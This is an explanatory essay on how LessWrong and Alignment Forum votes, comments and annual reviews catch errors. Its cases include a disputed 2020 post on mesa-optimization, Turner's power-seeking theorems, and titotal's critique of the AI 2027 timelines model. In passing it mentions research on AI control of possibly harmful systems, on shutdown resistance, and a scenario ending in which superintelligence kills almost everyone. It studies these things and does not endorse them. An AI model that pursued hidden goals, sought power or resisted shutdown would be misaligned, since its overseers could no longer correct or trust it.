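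The post's author thought the result was a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs its own search for ways to reach a goal. Many alignment researchers worry about this because the model's goal could differ from the one its developers intended. The author took the result as tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards such models, and found it alarming. One commenter called learning with frozen weights "crazy" and thought it was a big deal.

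### What basic theory predicts

On 19 August Rohin Shah objected that anyone who knew basic reinforcement learning theory should have expected the result. The paper studied bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing which one pays best.

Suppose there are two machines. One pays out 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and a coin toss before each game decides which is which. A player who always uses the left machine will win 50 rounds in 100 on average. A player who pays attention can do much better. If the left machine pays out on the first try, the chance that it is the good one rises from 50 to 90 percent:

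0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If it doesn't pay out, the chance falls to 10 percent and the player should switch. Someone who always picks the machine that looks better so far will win about 89 rounds in 100.

The best strategy therefore must depend on the results of earlier rounds, which amounts to learning which machine is better. Training rewards the network for winning, so if training works, it will produce a network that learns in this sense. The weights can stay frozen because the network's changing activity stores the record of wins and losses. Readers who knew this had no reason to worry more about mesa-optimization after reading the post.

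Shah also argued that the result was almost no evidence that the network runs a search. In the game above, a player can follow the best strategy by keeping a single running count, raising it when a result favours the left machine and lowering it when a result favours the right one. Few people would call that a search, but someone who watched only the player's choices could not tell it from a more elaborate method. A commenter suggested that the network might use a similarly simple rule. Another replied that researchers in this area think such networks learn something closer to full statistical inference, partly because of the networks' internal activity.

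### Votes from people who saw the flaw

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the idea of mesa-optimization, agreed with Shah. He thought nothing in the result was new and that it revealed nothing about the network's internal structure. He had upvoted the post anyway to encourage more posts about academic papers.

The site's guidance on voting allows this, but a reader who saw the score could not tell his encouragement from an expert's endorsement.

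The moderator who curated the post wrote afterwards that they had mostly relied on two colleagues' judgment, partly because they hadn't seen much disagreement. A lack of disagreement is weak evidence if the people who could object tend to stay silent. Suppose that 70 percent of popular posts are sound, and that 80 percent of sound posts and 60 percent of flawed ones go a week without a serious objection. A week without one should then raise the moderator's confidence in a post from 70 percent to only 76 percent.

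Shah later added a note crediting a commenter called Nevan, who had already objected that the paper was not much evidence of a search.

Another participant in the thread thought it fine for readers to upvote a curated or high-scoring post without reading it carefully, because curation and karma should already guarantee quality. If many readers do this while moderators are guided by readers' reactions, a post can gain a lot of approval without anyone having checked it.

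Shah was 98 percent confident that most of the upvoters had missed the point. He guessed that many readers hadn't checked the details, and that those who had didn't know enough to see the problem. He also raised the possibility that members upvote anything that supports their side.

One commenter thought Shah was making too much of the record, because four other posts also had more than 50 Alignment Forum karma and the differences among the five were mostly noise. The commenter saw the real mistake as the post reaching that group at all.

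Another commenter suggested that moderators make sure they understand a post's main point before they curate the post or promote it to the Alignment Forum. If readers were likely to misunderstand the point, a moderator could first ask the author privately to clarify it. The commenter didn't know how much work this would take, but in this case one message to Shah might have been enough.

### What changed, and what the author defended

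The post had 58 Alignment Forum karma when Shah commented, and it soon began to lose votes. Shah thought that readers who downvote a post make it less visible but also tell the author to feel bad about writing it, which he had wanted to avoid. Withdrawing upvotes instead felt gentler to him, though he admitted that it made no difference to the author. In either case, later readers see a lower score without learning what was wrong.

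Several people also changed what they had written. The moderator edited the curation notice to say that they no longer particularly endorsed the post and had not really vetted Shah's comment either. The commenter who had found the result crazy was now less sure. The author added a bracketed note directly after the claim about mesa-optimization, saying that some commenters, such as Shah and Hubinger, disagreed. The note is in the right place, but it leaves the claim unchanged and does not explain the objection.

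The author still partly believed the claim, so they did not withdraw it. Before replying in full, they asked Shah to confirm a summary of the objection, to avoid arguing against a position that nobody held. They then asked why, if the result was so obvious, it had surprised the DeepMind researchers, all but one of whom had worked on machine learning papers before. Researchers at OpenAI had described a similar network in much the same terms.

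Shah conceded that the surprise counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists. But he pointed out that DeepMind's paper was written for neuroscientists, who may well have found it new, and that OpenAI's paper did not present its result as surprising. He accepted the description of the network as having learned a learning algorithm but objected to readers changing their minds because of it.

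The author also argued that some of these networks do seem to search. Researchers had tested whether a network only repeated what had worked before or planned ahead using a model of its surroundings, and they thought it planned. Another network quickly found its way out of mazes, which is hard to imagine without some kind of search.

Shah answered that people meant different things by "search". Under a broad meaning, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning counts as a mesa-optimizer because it must be able to learn quickly, so the claim is true by definition and no experiment can make it more likely. A narrow meaning depends on the procedure inside the network, which good behaviour alone can't reveal because the network may have memorised what to do.

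The author's best argument drew on a theory of the brain from Botvinick's group. The group thinks the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns in its own way, much as their network did. If so, the brain, the only generally intelligent system we know of, already has this feature, and future AI systems might develop it too. This argument doesn't depend on the bandit result being surprising, but it is only as strong as the theory of the brain behind it.

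### Do early reactions sway later voters?

The 2020 voters may have copied each other, or many of them may have made the same mistake independently. LessWrong users had suspected copying for years. In February 2012 one of them noticed that the first comment on high-scoring articles often began with "upvoted". Another user replied that a good article could cause both the comment and the votes.

To separate these explanations, Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* randomized the first reaction to an article. After publishing an article, Gwern tossed a coin and used a second account to comment either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". The second account never voted on the article. Gwern recorded the article's karma 30 days later, and recruited other authors to do the same with their posts. Gwern planned to run the experiment for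 a year but lost interest after about seven months.

By then there were 17 posts. The eight that had received praise averaged 44 karma, and the nine that had received criticism averaged about 21. But one very popular post with 120 karma accounted for much of the gap, and without it the first average falls to 33. If the comments made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11 percent of the time, or 20 percent without the popular post. (Another statistical model gave a much more impressive result, but it assumes that scores vary far less than these did.)

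The experiment was too small to settle the question. Even if the true effect were as large as the gap that remains when the popular post is excluded, Gwern would have needed about 50 posts for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. One reader also thought the stock reasons were so odd that people may have reacted to their strangeness more than to the praise or criticism.

The votes on the planted comments gave a clearer result. The criticisms averaged about minus 6 and the praise stayed close to zero, although both were equally empty. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to badly argued criticism but not to "fluffy praise". Another user considered this a dangerous weakness, because it rewards people who agree without thinking. This voting pattern gives critics good reason to explain their objections properly, but a reader who correctly senses a problem and can't yet say what it is will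 probably lose karma by mentioning it.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), had clearer results. The researchers worked with a news site similar to Reddit and, according to MIT News, manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Some comments got an upvote as soon as they appeared, some got a downvote, and a control group got neither. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team had to assign the votes at random because a comment may have a high rating simply because it is good.

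The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it too. If 50 in every 1,000 first viewers would have upvoted a comment anyway, the extra vote raised that to 66. The effect accumulated, and the final ratings of these comments were 25 percent higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they attracted more downvotes, but also enough corrective upvotes that the net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

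If the same 25 percent applied to the learning-algorithms post, a lucky start could have raised its score from about 46 to 58. That would have been enough to lift it above the four other posts that scored over 50, but not to make an ignored post popular, and most of its votes would still need another explanation.

It is also unclear how well these figures apply to LessWrong. The 2013 study found herding, in which people follow earlier votes, on the topics of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or IT. The site it studied also did not sort comments by popularity. A LessWrong user pointed out in *Meta*, a post about the study, that the bias should be worse on a forum that does, because an early vote also affects how many people see the comment.

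Experiments on Reddit, which ranks by score, partly support this. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports that a single random upvote raised the average final score of posts and a single random downvote lowered it, but the downvote did not reduce a post's chance of getting a very high score. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) covers 93,019 posts and 128,316 comments, and uses artificial votes cast after a random delay instead of always at the start, which is closer to how an expert would arrive at a flawed post. Other readers would tend to cancel an expert's early downvote on a site like the one in the 2013 study, while on Reddit the downvote would tend to bring the score down further.

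Nobody seems to know which of these LessWrong resembles more, and communities differ a good deal. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) studied Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found that gold badges next to a writer's name affected votes twice as much on the English site as on the mathematics site. Perhaps people rely less on reputation when they can check an answer for themselves. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) estimated herding and the advantage of a high position on the page for 120 Stack Exchange communities. The same methods might work on LessWrong's voting records.

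Some evidence also favours votes. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) found that popularity on Reddit and Hacker News reflected the quality of articles more closely than earlier experiments had suggested. But Stoddard defined quality as the share of votes an article would get if the site showed every article to the same number of people without bias. By that definition, a post that most readers misunderstand and like is high quality. Removing herding would make the score a better measure of what readers think, but this helps only if they can recognise the error.

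### How critiques score against the posts they criticise

Good critiques often get high scores on LessWrong. Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to fear AI reached 905 karma. Christiano's reply two weeks later reached 887, and for a time these were the two highest-scoring posts on the site. A 2023 post by Matthew Barnett that points out an error in one of Yudkowsky's books has more than 360 karma.

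The *AI 2027* scenario appeared on LessWrong on 3 April 2025 and reached 676 karma. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) appeared 77 days later and reached 372, a little over half as much. This gap doesn't measure how much more convincing readers found the original, because the critique is about the forecasting model and many people presumably upvoted *AI 2027* for its story. Readers can also upvote both, and some probably did because they wanted to see the argument continue.

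The scores also depend on when they were counted. After the earliest counts, the score of titotal's critique grew by about a third on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, reaching 286 on the EA Forum. *AI 2027* also had eleven more weeks to collect votes, and its large audience outside the forum may have sent it readers who never saw the critique.

Scores from different years are even harder to compare, because the number of voters changes and a user's votes gain weight over time, but the site doesn't recalculate earlier votes. Ranking posts within a single year avoids most of this problem. Among LessWrong posts from 2025, *AI 2027* ranked third and titotal's critique 22nd, ahead of many well-known pieces of research. An interested reader of the forum would almost certainly have seen both.

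A high score also brings a post a wider audience, because a LessWrong podcast narrates every curated post and every post with at least 125 karma. The podcast included titotal's critique. Comments don't qualify, so a critique posted as a comment, like Shah's, cannot reach these listeners however many upvotes it gets.

These critiques are long posts about other, famous posts. A more typical correction is a short, accurate comment on an obscure theorem, and its karma depends on the few people who read far enough to reach it.

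### Have agreement votes and expert karma helped?

LessWrong has added agreement votes since 2020, but posts don't have them, so they would not have prevented this mistake. Hubinger still could not have used votes both to encourage the author and to mark the conclusion as wrong.

The moderator who curated the learning-algorithms post wished at the time for more varied reactions to show how readers felt about it. They weren't sure which reaction would have fit, because the problem was more that the post seemed confused than that people disagreed with it. An agreement score on posts would have the same problem. The post reported the experiment accurately but drew a weak conclusion from it, so a careful reader might have agreed with nine tenths of it. A reaction attached to the sentence about mesa-optimization would have been more useful.

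Agreement votes can still help in the comments below a post. If a critic and the author argue there, later readers can see which side most voters agreed with, even when voters upvoted both for being thoughtful. But voters can also see each other's agreement votes, so the herding that Muchnik and his colleagues found could affect these votes too.

Alignment Forum karma already existed in 2020, and members' own votes produced the record score. Shah chose to criticize this score because he didn't expect ordinary LessWrong users to know reinforcement learning. But membership shows that someone has done good work on alignment, which might be in decision theory or philosophy. The forum also had so few members that a score of 58 may have come from only twenty or thirty people. One expert who votes to encourage an author can noticeably change such a small total.

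Researchers could test whether the score has become more reliable since then. They would match each post that critics later showed to be flawed with a sound post of similar age and topic, then check whether Alignment Forum karma separates the two groups better than ordinary karma. They would need the scores from before the first objection, because later votes partly reflect the correction.

### When the votes favoured the correction

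Voting also worked well in the learning-algorithms thread. Readers upvoted Shah's comment to the top, above comments from people who had found the result exciting, so anyone who scrolled past the end of the post would see the objection first. They did this even though the comment was blunt, came a week late and contradicted a post that many of them had upvoted.

One commenter worried that Shah's tone would discourage people from reporting what AI companies say about their own systems. Another thought some discouragement is healthy if it makes people more careful about their claims. The votes on the comment suggest readers were at least willing to hear the criticism.

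Curation also helped bring out the objection. The curation notice had asked for more commentary on the result, and one participant thought this partly prompted the discussion. Shah might never have replied to a less prominent post. But the post's prominence also drew readers before he posted his correction, and those who read the post in its first week would have had to come back to see his comment.

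## Does the yearly review catch what the comments missed?

The annual review gives readers a reason to come back to old posts. Each winter, LessWrong users nominate posts from the previous year, write reviews of them and vote on which were the most valuable.

LessWrong calls its annual review "kind of like our site's peer review process" and suggests that reviewers ask whether later work or criticism has invalidated a post. But the reviewers are volunteers who read whatever interests them, whereas a journal editor looks for reviewers for every paper that seems worth reviewing.

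### How the review works

The review takes about two months. Users nominate posts by voting for them in the first two weeks, and a post with two positive votes goes on to a month of discussion. It needs at least one written review, a special kind of comment, during that month to reach the two-week final vote. Voters have to at least skim a post's reviews before they finalise their vote on it.

Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so someone could give 11 posts a 9 or 50 posts a 4. In the review of 2024 posts, the team also weighted each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. One user thought that having so many points gave very active readers even more influence, because hardly anyone else would know enough posts to use them all.

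Voters rate how important a contribution each post was, so a flawed post that influenced many people can outrank a correct one that few people used.

The LessWrong team wants initial excitement to fade and flaws to surface before anyone votes. According to its list of past reviews, it opened the review of 2024 posts on 1 December 2025 and published the results on 7 February 2026. By then, the oldest posts were 25 months old and the newest 13 months. In seven of the eight cases of correction lag, the first sound objection came within about three months.

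### Most posts never get a second look

These are the figures for posts from 2024.

| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,826 | 100% | – |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% | 29.2% |
| Displayed as the best of the year | 50 | 1.0% | 25.5% |

Nobody nominated the other 4,155 posts, so the review did nothing to uncover flaws in them. The count of 196 excludes any posts that people reviewed but voters rejected, so reviewers may have looked at somewhat more. Even so, only 94 people wrote reviews, and of the 363 who voted, only 135 cast six or more votes.

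A flawed post that misled many people is more likely to be nominated than a forgotten one, so the review may catch the mistakes that matter most. But users nominate a post by giving it a positive vote, and someone who thinks the post is wrong has little reason to do that. A member of the LessWrong team said that people occasionally nominate posts they consider bad so that others will look back at them.

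Any review lets a post into the final vote, so a critic who writes a post's first review can help it win. The critic could wait for somebody else to write a favourable review, but would then have to keep checking for one. One user suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical, so that it would not qualify the post for the vote. A staff member pointed out that a review also brings the post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

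Another user proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that many people had loved but turned out to be false or badly confused. A staff member thought people could already make such a list by looking for posts with high karma and poor review results. That would find some candidates, but it could not separate false posts from those that had become dated or that nobody had reviewed.

Even leading posts can get little scrutiny. In January 2026, Raymond Arnold extended the discussion phase and asked for deeper reviews, especially critical ones, of the posts most likely to reach the top ten. A table from that time appears to show reviewers for only three of the ten leading posts.

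### How Alex Turner reviewed his own theorems

Authors can review their own posts, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner wrote one of the most thorough of these reviews. It concerns a set of theorems about power from his December 2019 post, now titled *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. Turner measured a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

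The basic idea is that most goals are easier to reach with more options. Suppose an agent faces two doors, with one room behind the left door and three behind the right. If it is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, it should go right for three quarters of its possible goals.

Partly because Turner had misinterpreted a result, the original post claimed without conditions that the best strategies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the error before the annual review began, and Turner quickly amended the post and published an explanation.

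Turner rewrote the post for the review a year later. He explained in *2019 Review Rewrite* (2020) that he had wondered whether the general claim might still be true for some other reason, but had found a counterexample that didn't depend on his definition of power. The new version described conditions under which power-seeking is more likely to be the best strategy.

The unconditional claim can fail with a different set of rooms. Under any given goal, each room now has a 60 percent chance of giving 1 point on every visit, and otherwise gives nothing. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to two circuits of 100 rooms each, and the agent can choose which one to walk round forever.

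Averaged over all goals, the agent can earn 0.6 points per step on the left and about 0.63 on the right, because it can pick the better circuit there. The right door therefore gives it more power. But the left door is better for most goals, because for 60 percent of them the left room gives 1 point at every step, which a circuit of 100 rooms will almost never match.

John Wentworth reviewed the post too. He considered it excellent but spent most of his review on its weaknesses, above all that the model treats the whole world as one object without parts. In a strategy game, he argued, units and buildings come and go, and only a few resources that every player wants matter in the long run. He thought a theory should explain which features of the world make agents compete for the same things. Turner accepted the criticism and wrote that he was rarely so excited to read a critical review.

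Other readers doubted how much the theorems could support. One asked whether the same mathematics might have reassured people if Turner had presented it as a proof that agents avoid irreversible changes. Turner replied that even an agent that keeps its options open for now will eventually use them up. Another thought nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk.

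The accompanying paper also went through peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Turner reported that two reviewers were very positive, while a third was very negative and identified real shortcomings, which Turner then fixed.

In his review, Turner was still excited about the post. On 16 May 2023, outside any annual review, he added a note at the top saying its narrow technical claims were correct but the post was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning, and warned that it could harm readers' intuitions.

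The comments dealt with the false statement quickly, and the yearly review led to a better statement of the theorem. But Turner took almost two and a half more years to conclude that the theorem mattered little, a judgment nobody could have reached by checking the proof.

### What other reviews have changed

Some reviewers of 2024 posts also used the extra time to reconsider a post's value. One wrote that a post by Richard Ngo was factually right but far less valuable than people had thought, because Ngo and many readers had underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. That judgment depends on events after publication, so a commenter in the first week could hardly have made it with confidence.

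One author reviewed their own post comparing evolution with AI training more bluntly, saying it was badly written and had deserved the pushback it got. The author then restated the post's argument about why evolution did not give people the single goal of spreading their genes.

It is harder to tell how much reviews affect the ranking. In an early count for 2024, a post by Ryan Greenblatt led and one by Joe Carlsmith came second, but Carlsmith's post won the final vote. Reviews may have contributed to the change, but different people may also have voted in the two rounds. The organiser who announced the results said that at least one review by Zack Davis had influenced their vote, which most reviews had not done. LessWrong voters disagreed with Davis more than with any other reviewer.

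A critical review can matter even if the post it criticizes still ranks high. One of the leading posts in the review of 2023 was about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Wentworth argued against the value of this research in a January 2025 post that reached 387 karma. People who skim LessWrong's page of best posts see a line from his criticism next to the AI control post.

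### How later readers see a review

Staff show a one-line excerpt from a review wherever the site features a winning post, as long as the review has at least 10 karma. They advise critics to put their most important argument in the first sentence, because that may be all a casual reader sees.

Arnold would ideally like the review to get authors to fix notable errors in their posts. In practice, he wrote, people disagree about what counts as an error and how serious it is, so the team tries to make the disagreement visible instead. This works well for a dispute over whether a research programme is worthwhile, since neither side may ever persuade the other. It works less well for a theorem with a counterexample, because a reader who sees a sentence of criticism next to a prize-winning theorem may take it for just another opinion.

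The excerpt also helps only readers of winning posts. If voters leave a post out of the top 50, perhaps because a reviewer showed that it was wrong, the review stays in the comments. The organiser RobertM launched the review of 2024 posts by arguing that the site needs some way to check whether ideas that once excited people still make sense, but wrote that spreading the corrections afterwards "can be pretty hopeless".

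### Would technical peer review work better?

In January 2023, LessWrong staff invited alignment researchers to treat the review of 2021 posts, 88 of which were about alignment, as a trial for a proper review process in their field. They mentioned that Shah had wanted such a process. Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He expected forum reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, and to say little about the details, which he usually found the most useful part of a review.

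Shah also argued that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors they reviewed. Another participant objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes. If an author misses one in ten errors and a weaker reviewer misses half, together they will miss one in twenty, if they don't tend to overlook the same ones. Shah accepted this point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

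A participant who defended the annual review suggested that timing might be part of the problem. Detailed checks are probably most useful soon after publication, while a post's importance is easier to judge a year or two later.

Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the December 2023 critique of the latent-knowledge method, argued for more reviewing. He thought it would catch some errors, pick out the most important results, make people write more clearly and help research groups use each other's work. He doubted that researchers already got enough criticism from colleagues, because criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use.

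One doctoral student in AI safety went further, arguing on the EA Forum that the forums' comments and votes are no substitute for established peer review. In the student's view, commenters often lack expertise and cannot stop publication, so authors can ignore them. If an argument ends unresolved six replies deep, the post stands and hardly anyone reads the argument. The student accepted that researchers should explore unreviewed ideas, but thought policymakers should rely on work that has passed review.

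Farquhar said alignment researchers avoid existing journals and conferences because even a fast decision takes four months, few reviewers know the field, and many put in little effort. He imagined a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return the first reviews within two weeks. Another commenter feared that a separate journal would divide researchers' attention, and preferred paying for structured reviews on the Alignment Forum.

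### The Alignment Journal

A journal much like the one Farquhar described now exists. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions. Kosoy, who helped find Turner's error, is one of its eight senior editors.

The organisers first tried paying reviewers at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a public summary, which came to about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors afterwards.

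The Alignment Journal proposed paying reviewers a base of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with bonuses for speed and for writing the summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week before the four-week deadline, would earn $600, or $75 an hour if it took eight hours. But Gillen and Harwood needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in the resampling theorem, and a reviewer who stopped after eight might well have missed it.

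Each accepted paper comes with a "reviewer abstract", a reviewer's description of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. Readers are more likely to see criticism there than deep in a comment thread. Authors who cannot agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors may withdraw the paper. Under the plan, rejected and withdrawn papers get no public summary, although reviewers may publish their own comments. Since authors must post a preprint before they submit, a paper that fails review can stay online with no sign that it failed.

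The Alignment Journal will also leave out much of what appears on the forums. It seeks claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. It welcomes counterexamples and refutations of published results, so Gillen and Harwood's work would probably qualify if they wrote it up as a paper. It rejects tests of what models can do unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance, which would probably rule out the forecasting bot.

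According to the Alignment Journal, the organisers also plan to give reviewers an AI-written report on the paper. Reviewers would receive it only after submitting their own first report, so that it does not influence them.

It is too early to know how many errors this process will catch. Around the time it opened, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review, with three of nine reviewer places filled. Experts may remain hard to find even with payment.

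Other schemes are at an earlier stage. In April 2026 The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) invited discussion of how the organisation could review AI governance research promptly. It had eight responses and no confirmed date for a call.

### The posts of 2025

The last six annual reviews all opened between 1 and 5 December, and their results came out in the first week of February. On that timetable, the results for 2025 posts are due in early February 2027. The 2025 posts include *AI 2027*, titotal's critique of its timelines model, and DeepMind's reply on shutdown resistance.

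So does the resampling post, which still had no warning in August 2026. A reviewer could supply one, but the post would first need positive votes from two people to reach the discussion phase.

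## How much of a correction reaches readers outside the forums?

A warning on the resampling post would reach most of the people who need it, because hardly anyone looks for that theorem outside LessWrong. *AI 2027* has a much wider audience, and many of its readers have never opened LessWrong. They found the scenario on its own website, in a video or in a newspaper.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland and other colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. The scenario describes how an AI company might automate its own research in 2027 and soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, the superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks after publication. US Vice President JD Vance also read the scenario,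 according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Oliver Habryka, Raymond Arnold and another member of LessWrong's staff built the AI 2027 website, according to the AI Futures Project. But titotal published the main critique of AI 2027's timelines model on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so visitors to the website would only learn of the critique if somebody told them.

### How the timelines model works

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of five supplements to the story, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This system would do the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 times as many copies of it as it has engineers.

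The simpler of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate. The method starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success, which Lifland and Jurkovic estimated was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need one of ten years.

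They gave similar odds to two kinds of growth. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In their superexponential version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the time needed for n doublings, in months, is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The table shows how long each curve takes to go from a 15-minute horizon to a given longer one, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up its own development.

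| Time horizon needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 148 months | 44 months |

### titotal's objections

The last row shows titotal's objection to the growth curve. Since 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, the total time never exceeds 45 months, so the superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the team's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026.

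Lifland answered that someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give superexponential growth a lower probability, because the case for it is stronger at long horizons. This is a fair answer about nanosecond horizons, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10 percent less time rather than 5 or 15. The original model included no uncertainty about that figure, even though the result depends heavily on it.

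titotal also thought the evidence for the curve was weak. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, against 7 months for the whole period since 2019. But the recent figure rested on few models, and a switch to a faster constant pace would fit it as well as continuous acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than moving from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

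The team also misinterpreted an apparent trend of companies releasing models sooner after training them. They took it as a sign of acceleration, but it would mean that progress was slower than the release dates suggest. For example, if a company releases two models a year apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second after one month, it finished them 18 months apart.

The third objection was to a graph the team had posted on X. It looked like the model's forecast, but the curve did not match what the model usually produced. This mattered most to outside readers, since few of them would run the code to check.

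### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied in the comments for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped the argument about release dates, and awarded titotal $500. They also apologised for having updated the model without announcing it. But they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, called their model the best available, and challenged critics to build a better one. They first wrote that the critique would not change their median date much, then edited the comment to say that it might.

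One dissatisfied reader argued that if the authors had chosen the technical details to fit their intuitions, the forecast had some value as evidence of what some well-informed people believed, but was not an extrapolation of known trends. Lifland thought this was partly right and considered adding a prominent disclaimer. He hesitated because people outside the LessWrong community might then decide that the forecast was useless, though he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning.

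By the time the full response came late in 2025, the team had calculated how the corrections affected the simpler method. Fixes suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few small ones from the team, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

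Nine months of that delay came from a bug that titotal's critique had exposed. In the model, AI already speeds up AI progress a little, and this effect grows over time. For a speed-up that is 1.1 times now and reaches 8.5 times once superhuman coders exist, the team intended a value of 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06.

The authors regarded corrections of this size as normal for such an uncertain subject and rejected the word "bad". They had also become more confident in superexponential growth. They are right that 30 percent is still a serious possibility. But someone who had made plans based on the first version would surely have wanted to know that the probability had nearly halved.

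On 31 December 2025 the team replaced the model. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports that the new model forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it models a smaller AI speedup of research before then.

The critique by titotal was about the model published with *AI 2027*, and it doesn't mean that AI is progressing slowly. A forecast can do well even if its model has serious faults. When the team compared the story with events in mid-2026, it judged that reality was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted.

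### What the project's website shows

The corrections to *Timelines Forecast* are now much easier to find than those to the resampling post. The page opens with two dated notices about the May 2025 update and the December 2025 replacement. Lifland and Jurkovic explain the bug within the passage it affected, giving the intended and actual results. They kept the argument about release dates in a footnote but labelled it mistaken. They also recorded that, four days after publication, they changed one upper limit from 2050 to later than 2050.

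The site's corrections still have gaps. The first notice is dated 7 May, but titotal reported that the site changed on 8 June. The summary table has a row for the May update but none for the model without the bug. The text credits Peter Johnson for the May changes and does not name titotal, so a visitor can learn what was wrong without learning that a long critique exists.

The website also has the disclaimer about intuitive judgment, dated December 2025. People who followed the comments on LessWrong had read much the same admission in June, about six months before the website's readers, who were less likely to guess it for themselves.

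All these notes are in a supplement, and most visitors come for the story. Even the reviewers focused on the story. The team had advertised that hundreds of people gave feedback on *AI 2027*, but one member later said that almost none of the people sent the timelines write-up seemed to have looked at it. The team had spent roughly 5 percent as much effort on the timelines model as on the scenario. It asked FutureSearch, the company that had found faults in four papers on AI forecasting, for help with the model, but mainly wanted its forecasters to estimate the inputs. Nobody raised titotal's objections before publication.

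### Did the story depend on the model?

A correction to the model matters less if the story was never based on it. In AXRP's *50* (August 2026), an episode of an interview podcast about AI safety, Lifland said the team copied its forecast of computing power more or less directly into the story. The timelines forecast came later, when moving the events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so it served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

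The story used 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication his median had moved to 2028, partly because of the modelling. The team said in the story's first footnote that its medians were later than 2027, and that the scenario showed something closer to the most likely year. Kokotajlo said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

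Habryka went further on LessWrong and wondered whether the team should have left out the supplements, which he saw as rough checks on beliefs that people already held for other reasons. Another commenter replied that people outside AI research were usually very surprised to hear that the models had not generated the story.

That misunderstanding makes the correction harder to pass on. A reader who thinks the date was calculated will trust it too much at first, and may dismiss the whole scenario on hearing that the calculation had a bug. To interpret the bug correctly, the reader has to know how little the scenario depended on the model, which was discussed mostly in comments.

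### Should the authors have gone to a journal?

The economist Tyler Cowen brought the critique to a different audience when he called it excellent on his blog, under a headline about modelling errors in "AI doom circles". Cowen had argued for years that claims about AI catastrophe need formal models and traditional peer review, and he felt the episode proved him right.

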